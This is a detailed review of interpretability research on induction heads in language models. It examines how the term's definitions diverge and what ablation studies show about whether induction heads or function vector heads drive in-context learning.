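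*Mamba* (2023), which introduced an alternative to the transformer, changes the claim in another way. It uses "induction heads" as the name of a test task, in which a model has to recall what followed an earlier token, and calls the task "surprisingly predictive" of in-context learning in large language models. Olsson and colleagues had found that induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training, but they had not shown that trained models that are better at induction are also better at in-context learning. Their data could hardly have shown this, because the token-loss difference was nearly the same in all their models with more than one layer.

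Yin and Steinhardt understate the scope of the 2022 study when they write that Olsson and colleagues studied attention-only models with one to three layers. The study covered models of up to 40 layers and included ablations in small models with MLP layers. They also cite it for the "prevailing view" that induction heads are the key mechanism of few-shot learning, which goes beyond what Olsson and colleagues measured. Yin and Steinhardt themselves distinguish few-shot accuracy from the token-loss difference, and they consider this the main reason their results seem to contradict the earlier ones. Part of what they refute is therefore a claim that became associated with the 2022 paper after it was published.

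Other authors stayed closer to the original claims. *FlexModel* (2023), a paper on software for studying large models, reports that Olsson and colleagues "theorize" that induction heads are the primary driver of in-context learning. Xu and colleagues say the importance of induction heads is "generally believed", which accurately describes opinion in the field. Barez and colleagues (2026) say that ablations show induction heads causally supporting in-context learning "in the attention-only model". The evidence supports a slightly broader claim, since the 2022 ablations also showed a contribution in small models with MLP layers.

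## Does "induction head" name one kind of thing?

As other papers repeated the claim about in-context learning, the meaning of "induction head" also began to change. Researchers now use the term for a behaviour, for a mechanism that produces this behaviour, and for several kinds of head that do something more abstract. What an experiment on "induction heads" shows depends on which of these the researchers studied.

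### One behaviour, several mechanisms

The term "induction head" now has two definitions. The mechanistic definition, which goes back to the 2021 paper, applies to the later head in the two-head circuit. The behavioural definition, from 2022, applies to any head that matches prefixes and copies on repeated random tokens, whatever its mechanism.

A head that meets the mechanistic definition also meets the behavioural one, but a head can meet the behavioural definition without meeting the mechanistic one. The one-layer smeared-key models had heads that behaved like induction heads without any previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence that GPT-2 uses a mechanism they call "pointer arithmetic".

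In the text "Mr Dursley and Mrs D", "D" is at positions 2 and 7 and "urs" is at position 3. In the two-head circuit, a previous-token head labels position 3 with the "D" before it. In pointer arithmetic, an earlier head instead attends from the second "D" to the first and copies the code for position 2 into the residual stream at position 7. The induction head uses this code, rotated one step forward, as its query and so attends to position 3. The earlier head therefore changes the induction head's query (Q-composition) rather than its keys.

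On simple repeated text, the two mechanisms produce the same attention pattern and the same prediction. But removing the previous-token head should disable the two-head circuit and leave pointer arithmetic intact. The mechanisms might also fail in different cases. If "D" had occurred at positions 2 and 40, the two-head circuit would label positions 3 and 41 separately. In pointer arithmetic, the earlier head would copy a weighted average of the two position codes, which might not clearly identify either position.

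### Do readers confuse the two definitions?

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong by Alexandre Variengien, argues that readers often switch from one definition to the other without noticing. Variengien, who had spent six months doing interpretability research at Redwood Research, describes a typical text that introduces induction heads as a circuit and then adds that they may account for most in-context learning. Researchers found the circuit in a two-layer model, but they identified the heads in large models by their behaviour. A reader who misses the switch will conclude that researchers know how induction heads work in large models, and Variengien had met people who believed this.

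He acknowledges that neither Anthropic paper makes this claim. But the 2022 paper makes the confusion easy. Its main hypothesis is about circuits in large models that have "the same or similar mechanism" as those in two-layer models, while its measurements select heads by behaviour. Olsson and colleagues state that they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers.

Some recent papers still make the switch. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces the two-head circuit and notes, citing Variengien, that the evidence from large models is mainly behavioural. But it still treats induction heads as evidence that large models unify many cases of pattern completion under "a single, learned circuit". *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that "induction circuits" are causally involved in in-context learning in eight small open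 models. Its evidence is that some heads have high prefix matching scores, from 0.87 to 0.98, and that ablating the top-scoring head makes a model worse at copying. This identifies only one head in each model, but a circuit needs at least two. Ablating the MLP block in the same layer also did about as much damage as ablating the head, or more.

Other papers avoid the problem. Barez and colleagues describe the two-head circuit only for small models and write that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger ones. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines induction heads by the two-layer mechanism, which is appropriate because the models it studies have two attention layers with one head in each. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes the circuit and then identifies heads by their attention on random tokens. It also scores previous-token heads, so it at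 least checks that both parts of the circuit are present.

The term is also sometimes used inconsistently for both a single head and a circuit of several. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines induction heads as a circuit of at least two heads, then in the next sentence uses "induction head" for just one of them. Neel Nanda's glossary uses "induction circuit" for the mechanism and reserves "induction head" for the behaviour, a distinction that would prevent this confusion.

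### How well does the simple mechanism fit?

Variengien thinks the two-head circuit is probably the best short description of the heads in the two-layer model, but far from a complete one. Redwood Research measured how complete the description is in two studies, each designed to answer a different question.

In 2022, Adam Scherlis described an experiment with idealised attention patterns. It recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head and about 65% for the induction head. These figures measure how much of a head's usefulness comes from attending to the positions the rule specifies, not how the head locates them. But Scherlis also reported that K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK circuit, and that the induction head's OV circuit sometimes treated tokens with similar meanings as if they matched.

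The second study tested the mechanism itself, in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers used causal scrubbing, a method they developed. If a hypothesis implies that an input to a component doesn't matter, they replace that input with what the model computes on an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still perform well.

*Causal scrubbing* gives a reason to replace a component's output with its output from another text rather than with zeros or averages. Suppose a model has a backup component that it uses only when the main component outputs zero. If researchers replace the main component's output with zeros, the backup takes over and the main component looks useless. If they insert its output from another text, the backup stays inactive and the model's performance drops.

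The researchers scored the model only on predictions that followed certain tokens, which they chose because induction tends to help after them. The original loss on these predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text. The study's percentages are shares of this 0.053 increase.

The naive hypothesis was the standard account of the circuit. The induction heads' queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and their keys depend only on the token before, by way of the previous-token head. The researchers tested each part alone and then all three together, and then refined the hypothesis step by step:

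| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds information from the last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Adds heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

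Under the naive hypothesis, the loss was therefore about 0.194, closer to the loss without working induction heads than to the original loss. Under the last hypothesis, it was about 0.166.

The queries were the weakest part of the standard account. The induction head relies partly on what first-layer heads have done to the current token, whereas the standard account assumes that it reads the token directly. Some of these first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. Because a first-layer head takes only the tokens themselves as input, its output is the same whichever copies it attends to, so in effect it re-encodes the current token. The previous-token head also did not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the model split the apostrophe into two tokens, the head tended to skip them and attend from "ve" to "I".

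The 35% figure is useful for comparing hypotheses, but it doesn't mean that the standard account describes 35% of the head. *Causal scrubbing* warns that such a percentage can be negative or exceed 100%, and is "not very meaningful as a fraction". Even in comparisons, a higher figure isn't always better, because a hypothesis that lets more information through rules out less. One version in this study reached 91% by making fewer specific claims. The average can also hide errors if a replacement improves some predictions and harms others.

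The low figure did not surprise some of the discoverers, who guessed it roughly right when the Redwood researchers asked them. The two-head circuit seems to be the main mechanism for induction in small attention-only models, but the heads use much more than that circuit, and there is little reason to expect larger models to be simpler.

### Heads that do more than copy

A different weakness of the behavioural definition is its reliance on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues chose them so that a head could succeed only by induction. Variengien points out that using random tokens also removes everything else the head might respond to. A head that does something complicated with ordinary text may fall back on induction when there is nothing else to use.

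His best example comes from research on how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to". Four of the heads involved are in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying, so all four count as induction heads. Two of them copy the right name, "Anna", into the prediction, while the other two act indirectly, by sending information through further heads that affect which name the first two copy. The test on random tokens doesn't distinguish these roles. It can also miss relevant heads, since Variengien reports in a comment below the post that some heads in the same model depend strongly on distant text but get low induction scores.

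Olsson and colleagues had seen such extra abilities themselves and considered them good news. If the same heads that copy random tokens also handle more abstract patterns, induction heads could explain more of in-context learning. They described three heads from their 13-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
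| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The model read the same sentence in English, French and German. During the later versions, the translation head attended to the word in the earlier ones whose translation should come next, even where the word order differed. It didn't always directly make the right word more likely, which fits its low copying score. The researchers guessed that later layers had to process its output.

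To test the pattern-matching head, they wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. From the colon of each new line, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the right places in earlier lines of the same type. With four equally common types, a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier lines would give them only about 25%. (The paper places this head in layer 8 in one passage and in layer 26 in another.)

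Olsson and colleagues suggested two explanations. The heads might carry out a general rule, "find something similar and continue in the same way", of which literal copying is the simplest case. Or they might copy literally when they read tokens directly and more abstractly when they read the output of earlier layers, where an English word and its French equivalent may look alike. Olsson and colleagues tested neither explanation. They had also picked the three heads by hand, so the examples show that one head can copy both literally and abstractly, but not that this is common.

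The largest models Olsson and colleagues studied contain a few "anti-copying prefix-search" heads, which attend to the right token without promoting it. Olsson and colleagues did not count these as induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) would count them, because it identifies induction heads by prefix matching alone. It leaves out the copying score because Hritik Bansal and colleagues found in 2023 that copying ability is spread over nearly all heads, so the score doesn't single out induction heads. That is a good reason not to use copying as the only test, but it doesn't justify dropping copying from the definition, since a head that finds the right token without promoting it isn't performing induction.

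### Copying words instead of tokens

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, started from a problem with translation. Equivalent words often have different numbers of tokens, so a head that copies one token at a time should struggle. They looked for heads that copy a whole word, using words such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing":

1. They gave the model random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again. They recorded each head's output at the last random token, where the model is about to predict "w".
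2. They replaced the first half with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy, and added "w" at the end.
3. They inserted one head's recorded output at the same position as before and measured how much the probability of "ax" after "w" increased.

A head that copies only the next token would copy "w" without making "ax" more likely. If the probability of "ax" rises, the head has probably copied the whole word. Feucht and colleagues call such heads concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they ran a similar test with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, heads' scores on the two tests were uncorrelated, and the top-ranked heads overlapped little. Concept heads also had much less effect on later tokens when the tokens to copy were random, so they seem to copy meaningful units.

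In Llama-2-7b, ablating token heads destroyed the ability to copy lists of nonsense tokens but left translation intact. Ablating concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not literal copying. The model could still copy English words with either group ablated, presumably because each group can do this alone. With the top 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased when made to copy a sentence, for instance writing "many times" for "many cases". The separation between the two groups was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

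They also recorded the output of the top 80 concept heads while the model translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted it while the model translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had carried a meaning that wasn't specific to any one language. On their project page, Feucht and colleagues show that the weights of these heads can extract different meanings from the last token of "cardinals", depending on whether the text is about sport, the Catholic Church or birds.

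The simple two-head circuit can't explain concept heads, which attend to the end of the word they are about to copy. If that word is "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", they attend to "wing". A previous-token head would label "wing" with "ax", but the concept head has to find a word that followed the current token, and that token comes just before "w". Something else must connect "wing" with what came before the whole word. A few heads attend to both the next token and the end of the next word, and in one of the two models tracked through training, some concept heads were good at copying tokens first. Token-copying heads and concept heads may therefore be related by development, even though they do different jobs in the trained model.

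### Roles and functions

Copying words still means copying something that appears in the text. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied a task that requires recognising a rule. Llama3-70B received two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and had to complete a third. The tokens were arbitrary and changed from one example to the next, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating an earlier answer. It was right 95% of the time.

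Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages. Heads in early layers replace each token with its role, A or B. "Symbolic induction heads" in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and later heads look up the token that has this role in the current example. To find the symbolic heads, the researchers used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules. With one earlier example instead of two, such a pair might look like this:

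| Rule | Example | To complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cat dog cat | sun cup | sun |
| ABB | dog cat cat | cup sun | sun |

They took a head's output from the second prompt and inserted it into the first. If the head carried the token "sun", the answer would stay "sun". If it carried the role B, the answer would shift towards "cup", which has that role in the first prompt. The heads that caused this shift were the symbolic induction heads. Ablating the strongest ones quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas they had to ablate nearly all of the control heads to get the same result.

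The symbolic heads are mostly not induction heads in the 2022 sense. Across the model, their scores correlated at only 0.13 with prefix matching, but at 0.82 with a measure of function vector heads, which encode what task the examples demonstrate. Yang and colleagues conclude that the symbolic heads and the function vector heads are essentially the same.

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied a case where the model has to copy an operation. Their prompts contained false sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". A model that picks up the pattern answers 7. To trace how the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2 does this, they replaced signals between particular components with those from a prompt of correct sums.

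The researchers found three groups of heads. At each wrong answer in the examples, previous-token heads attend to the equals sign before it, where the model had already prepared the correct sum, and seem to register the discrepancy. At the last equals sign, "function induction" heads attend to the earlier answers and pass on the operation "add one". Heads in the last two layers appear to combine the results. With 16 examples, the model answered with one more than the correct sum 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the output of six function induction heads with their output on correct sums, the model never did this and always gave the correct sum. Replacing six random heads made little difference.

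Several heads share the operation. One promotes the number that is one higher, another suppresses the original number, and a third promotes all higher digits. The same six heads also contributed to shifting letters of the alphabet and the answers to multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues studied only shifts of this kind and acknowledge that their circuit does not fully explain the model's behaviour.

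The wiring resembles the two-head circuit of ordinary induction, in which the previous-token head supplies the later head's keys and so affects where it attends. Here, the previous-token heads instead supply the later heads' values, which affect what they pass on. The function induction heads attend where an induction head would, to what followed earlier copies of the current token. But an ordinary induction head would then promote "3" or "5", which are both wrong.

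### Shared mechanisms and shared names

The extension closest to the original circuit comes from a different kind of model, the masked diffusion model, which fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that these models have a previous-token head and a next-token head in the first layer, and that both feed a group of induction heads in the second. They therefore contain the original two-head circuit and its mirror image. Removing either first-layer head shifts the prediction towards the one supported by the other.

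| Kind of head | Attends to | Passes on | Relation to the two-head circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion | Tokens matched through a neighbour on either side | That token | Same mechanism, extended |
| Pointer arithmetic | Token after an earlier copy | That token | Same behaviour, different mechanism |
| Function induction | Answers after earlier equals signs | Part of an operation | Similar parts, connected differently |
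| Translation and pattern matching (2022) | The equivalent of what comes next | A token, or input for later layers | Unknown |
| Anti-copying | Token after an earlier copy | Not that token | Shares the attention pattern |
| Concept induction | End of the word that comes next | The word's meaning | Needs more than a previous-token head |
| Symbolic induction | Last item of each earlier example | The role of the next item | Mostly different heads; an analogy |

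"Induction head" is therefore a precise name for a behaviour, but the mechanism can't be reliably inferred from it. Used more broadly, the term mainly means that a head looks for a similar case earlier in the text and uses what came after it.

This matters for the 2022 argument of Olsson and colleagues, who hoped that the heads they found with random tokens also did the abstract work. They had two examples of heads that did both, the translation head and the pattern-matching head. Feucht and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each scored every head in their models and found that the heads that copy literally were mostly different from those that handle meanings or roles. They used other models and narrower tasks, so their results don't rule out that some heads do both. But the results make it risky to infer how much a head contributes to more abstract in-context learning from its score on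 random tokens.

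## Do induction heads carry in-context learning in larger models?

Ablation gives more direct evidence of how much a head contributes to a task. Early ablations in larger models seemed to extend the 2022 claim to few-shot learning. Hritik Bansal and colleagues studied a model with 66 billion parameters in 2023. In the title of their 2024 paper, Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova called induction heads "an essential mechanism" for pattern matching. Yin and Steinhardt recount that few-shot accuracy fell significantly in both studies when the researchers removed induction heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) reports that Crosbie and Shutova's ablations cut the gain from examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

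Yin and Steinhardt argued in 2025 that such studies had mistakenly attributed the effects of function vector heads to induction heads. The output of a function vector head encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They based their argument on a comparison of the two kinds of head.

### How to find a function vector head

Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, each with colleagues, had independently found that researchers can extract a compact representation of a task from certain heads. When they add this "function vector" to the model's computation, the model performs the task without seeing any useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt used Todd's method to score every head in a model:

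1. They ran the model on 100 prompts for a task, each with ten worked examples, and averaged the head's output.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. "Hot: cold, big: small, up: down" might become "hot: down, big: cold, up: small".
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompts, replaced the head's output with its average from the intact ones, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

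If the model has to complete "fast:" and the probability of "slow" rises from 0.02 to 0.10, the head's score on this prompt is 0.08. The averaged output comes from many prompts with different words, so it can't simply contain the answer. It must contain something about the task that the shuffled examples lack.

For the induction score, Yin and Steinhardt measured prefix matching on repeated sequences of 50 random tokens, but did not test copying. They studied 12 models: seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four versions of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

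They counted the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores as induction heads, and the 2% with the highest function vector scores as function vector heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is about 20 of each. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the function vector score.

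### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt calculated the function vector scores on 26 tasks and measured the effect of ablation on 19 others, to avoid choosing and testing heads on the same tasks. The 19 included translating from English into German, naming the country of a national park, and picking the first of five items. Each prompt had ten examples. They ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads at once, replacing each head's output with its average, and compared the results with those of ablating random heads.

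When the researchers simply chose the highest-scoring heads, ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did, as in the earlier studies. Ablating function vector heads instead lowered accuracy even more, especially in larger models. As the researchers ablated more heads, though, the effects of ablating induction heads and function vector heads converged.

The correlation between the scores can explain this. In a model with 1,024 heads, a head at the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score ranks between about 50th and 100th. A researcher who ablates the top 10% by induction score, or 102 heads, therefore also removes many function vector heads. Accuracy then falls, and it looks as if induction was responsible.

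Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment "with exclusion". When they ablated induction heads, they spared any that were also in the top 2% of function vector heads and ablated the next-ranked induction heads instead. When they ablated function vector heads, they spared the top 2% of induction heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads now lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. The two kinds of head had similar effects only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

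When measured by the token-loss difference, however, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although this gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt attribute their disagreement with earlier studies to the choice of measure, the correlation between head types, and the small size of some of the models studied.

In models below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing either kind of head did not affect the token-loss difference much more than removing random heads did. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 ablations, in which Olsson and colleagues found clear effects in models that were also small. But Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time and froze the attention patterns, while Yin and Steinhardt removed groups of heads and spared some of the strongest. In a model with 48 heads, the top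 2% is a single head, so the result can depend heavily on which head it is.

### Could exclusion understate induction heads?

Exclusion leaves heads that score highly on both measures out of both ablations. If such a head helps with few-shot tasks partly by induction, the ablations miss that contribution. This could make induction look less important than it is, but it can't easily explain the contrast between the two kinds of head, because the same rule applied to both. In the seven models with no shared heads in the top 2%, exclusion also makes no difference until the ablation goes beyond that point.

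A greater asymmetry is that Yin and Steinhardt picked function vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers, but induction heads for where they attend in random text. Heads that help with 26 few-shot tasks will probably help with 19 more, whatever mechanism they use. Function vector heads therefore matter more for few-shot learning partly because of how researchers define them. The more informative result is that the remaining induction heads mattered no more than random ones, which the definition doesn't explain.

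Even so, a group of heads can have almost no net effect even when its members have large effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found this among candidate function vector heads in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to infer a rule from four labelled pairs of numbers, for example that a pair gets the label A if its sum is greater than 7. Some heads supported the right label, and others suppressed it. Wang measured their effects as changes in the log ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong label's. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the supporting heads lowered this log ratio by 0.25, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both groups left it almost unchanged. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations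 of model and rule family.

The same thing could have happened in Yin and Steinhardt's ablations. Because they identified induction heads by attention alone, their groups may have included anti-copying heads, which can work against induction heads. Removing both kinds together could hide the effect of each. An ablation that separated heads by their copying scores would show whether this happened.

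### When the answer is in the prompt

Many of the 19 tasks require an answer that the prompt doesn't contain, such as the German for an English word. Researchers call these tasks abstractive, and they call tasks whose answer appears in the prompt extractive. Induction should help mainly with extractive tasks, and ablations in several larger models show that it does.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, borrowed their design from psychological research on memory. In their main experiment, they gave a model 500 common words in random order, repeated the word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability of each of the other words coming next. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders so that associations between particular words would cancel out. They tested Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters,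 each with and without the further training that teaches models to follow instructions.

People who recall one item from a list tend to recall its neighbours next, on either side. Most of the models favoured only the word that had come right after the repeated one. The preference was weak in absolute terms, since one repeated word is little evidence that a whole passage is about to repeat. It was strongest in the basic Gemma model, which gave the next word a probability of about 0.07. Ablating the 30 heads with the highest induction scores lowered this to about 0.002, no higher than for a word picked at random from the 500. Ablating 30 random heads instead lowered it to 0.02.

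They then gave the models a few-shot task that consisted entirely of copying. In each prompt, every list of 14 letters was followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy the last list. They measured how often the model followed one letter with the letter that came next in the list. For the instruction-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this figure was 0.98. It fell to 0.28 when the researchers ablated 50 induction heads, but only to 0.90 when they ablated 50 random heads. The Qwen model showed a similar contrast, while Mistral and Gemma didn't reliably learn the task.

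Some extractive tasks need more than simple copying. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences from shuffled blocks of the same few tokens. With the blocks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", the token after "c" may be "a" or "b", depending on the block. A head that attends equally to every token that has followed "c" can't predict which comes next. In a harder version, the blocks themselves recurred in fixed orders.

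Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these sequences. When Saanum and colleagues set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models dropped to chance. The largest stayed above chance but got much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

Some of the induction heads, mostly in later layers, learned during the sequence to attend only to tokens from the right kind of block. They apparently relied on earlier heads that collect information about several preceding tokens. When the researchers ablated one such earlier head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right block. This mechanism extends the original two-head circuit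 and shows that induction heads can do more than repeat the last continuation, although the answer is still always a token that has appeared before.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* reports a similar dependence in Llama-3.1-8B. After ten examples, the model had to recognise whether an input contained a given pattern, such as a repetition. Ablating one induction head made little difference, but ablating more than three effectively disabled the model's ability to detect the pattern. The paper also reports that ablating these heads easily breaks the model, so some of the damage may not be specific to pattern detection.

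None of these three studies spared function vector heads, so the correlation between head types could have affected their results too. This is less worrying here, because copying a list of random letters is almost exactly what defines an induction head. Feucht and colleagues provide complementary evidence for this reading, since the models they studied could still translate words after losing their token-copying heads.

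### A few-shot result that seems to disagree

Sabry and Belz did find a substantial effect on few-shot tasks at 1 billion parameters. They trained models of three sizes, using the same amount of computation for every model of a given size. They trained some models only on natural text and others also on sequences of 20 random tokens followed by an exact copy, which should encourage induction heads to form. The chance that a natural text came with such a sequence fell steadily from 50% at the start of training to zero at the end.

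The researchers then ablated the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. The table gives the change as a percentage of each model's original accuracy.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads ablated | Natural text: random heads ablated | With extra copying: induction heads ablated | With extra copying: random heads ablated |
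|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The 17% improvement after random ablation in the smallest model suggests that these figures are noisy. But induction heads mattered more than random heads at every size and in both kinds of model.

This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's first ablation, the one without exclusion. Sabry and Belz chose heads by induction score alone, so their groups may have contained function vector heads. Their tasks also included capitalising words and choosing items from a list, where copying from the prompt helps. Because they took at least one head per layer, they would have chosen 30 of the 720 heads in the largest model. Only 12 of the 30 had a positive induction score in the model trained on natural text. The 19.5% drop is therefore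 not good evidence about induction heads in particular.

Sabry and Belz's training experiment is more informative. They conclude that the extra copying reliably increased the activity of induction heads, but their measurements support this only for the two smaller sizes. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had more induction heads and higher scores in the early layers. The extra copying never clearly improved few-shot learning, and the largest model did better on the 19 tasks without it. All the models trained with copying were also worse at predicting ordinary text. They depended less on their induction heads than the other models did, and Sabry and Belz conclude that researchers who strengthen a mechanism should also check whether the model comes to depend on it.

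### What the token-loss difference leaves out

Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations with exclusion in October 2026, on newer models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used the same 19 tasks and scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. In the standard model, the grown model and the looped model, function vector heads again mattered more for few-shot learning, and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference.

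They also measured how much each ablation raised the loss at every position in the text, which shows that the token-loss difference can mislead. Ablating function vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the damage then stayed roughly constant. Ablating induction heads did less damage at first, but the damage grew with position. Invented numbers show what this does to the difference:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
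|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads ablated | 3.02 | 2.72 | 0.30 |
| Function vector heads ablated | 3.20 | 2.85 | 0.35 |

In this example, ablating induction heads reduces the token-loss difference more, but ablating function vector heads harms the prediction at token 500 more. Similarly, when Kapl and colleagues ablated 9% of the standard model's heads, induction heads had more effect on the token-loss difference, but function vector heads were more important for predicting late tokens throughout the 4,096-token context. So a larger effect on the token-loss difference doesn't mean that induction heads matter more for predicting late tokens.

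The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads. When the researchers ablated many of these heads, both few-shot performance and the token-loss difference fell further than in the standard model. Induction heads also became more important than function vector heads for predicting tokens late in the text. The grown model may rely on induction heads more because duplicating layers also duplicates their heads. Ten of its 12 strongest induction heads came from two heads in the original four-layer model. Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at each size, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. But the importance of induction heads evidently depends on how a model is built and trained as well as on its size.

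The two measures of in-context learning also moved in opposite directions during training. Few-shot performance improved, while the token-loss difference declined in all the models because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of late ones.

### Do function vector heads grow out of induction heads?

Induction heads might also matter for few-shot learning by helping function vector heads develop. Yin and Steinhardt examined the seven Pythia models at eight training snapshots each. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising after that. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. The researchers found no heads that changed from function vector heads to induction heads.

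Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the function vector mechanism and then gives way to it. Or these heads may do both jobs throughout, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They prefer the first explanation because ablating function vector heads with low induction scores does considerable damage, which they argue shouldn't happen if function vector heads depended on a combination with induction. But the first explanation doesn't account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores.

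Snapshots of ordinary training can't show whether the earlier stage is necessary. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training, and Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained one model with 1 billion parameters in the usual way and another with most of the training signal for copying removed. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the text, the second token of the repeated pair didn't count towards the loss. If "Dursley" appeared twice as "D", "urs" and "ley", the second "urs" and "ley" stayed in the input, but predicting them correctly didn't lower the loss. The rule applied to 31.7% of the training tokens.

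At the end of training, the altered model's accuracy at copying repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. To check whether this was because it had learned from fewer tokens, the researchers trained a third model in which the same number of tokens, chosen at random, didn't count. After 5,000 steps, this third model copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the altered one.

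The altered model could still learn from a few examples. On 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each, such as naming a country's capital, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues left out examples with the right answer, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 15.1%, while the altered model reached 22.1%. Part of the ordinary model's original score had therefore come from copying. This was most obvious in three tasks about whole sentences, where its accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. Few-shot accuracy can include a good deal of copying unless researchers control for it.

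Function vector heads also formed in the altered model, and few-shot learning depended on them. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the altered model. Of the ten heads with the highest scores in the altered model, six made the right token less likely. So few-shot learning doesn't seem to need a large group of strong induction heads at any stage. The experiment can't show that it needs none, because the altered model kept some copying ability, and a few weak induction heads may be enough for function vector heads to start forming. Accuracy was also low, especially for translation, where neither model got much above 6%. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

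Şahin and colleagues also found that the token-loss difference rose suddenly in the ordinary model but got worse during training in the altered one, even though the altered model was just as good at abstractive tasks. When they recalculated it using only tokens that induction couldn't predict, the sudden rise in the ordinary model disappeared, and the two models no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. In a model of this size, then, the token-loss difference mostly measures copying, so we would expect it to depend on heads that copy.

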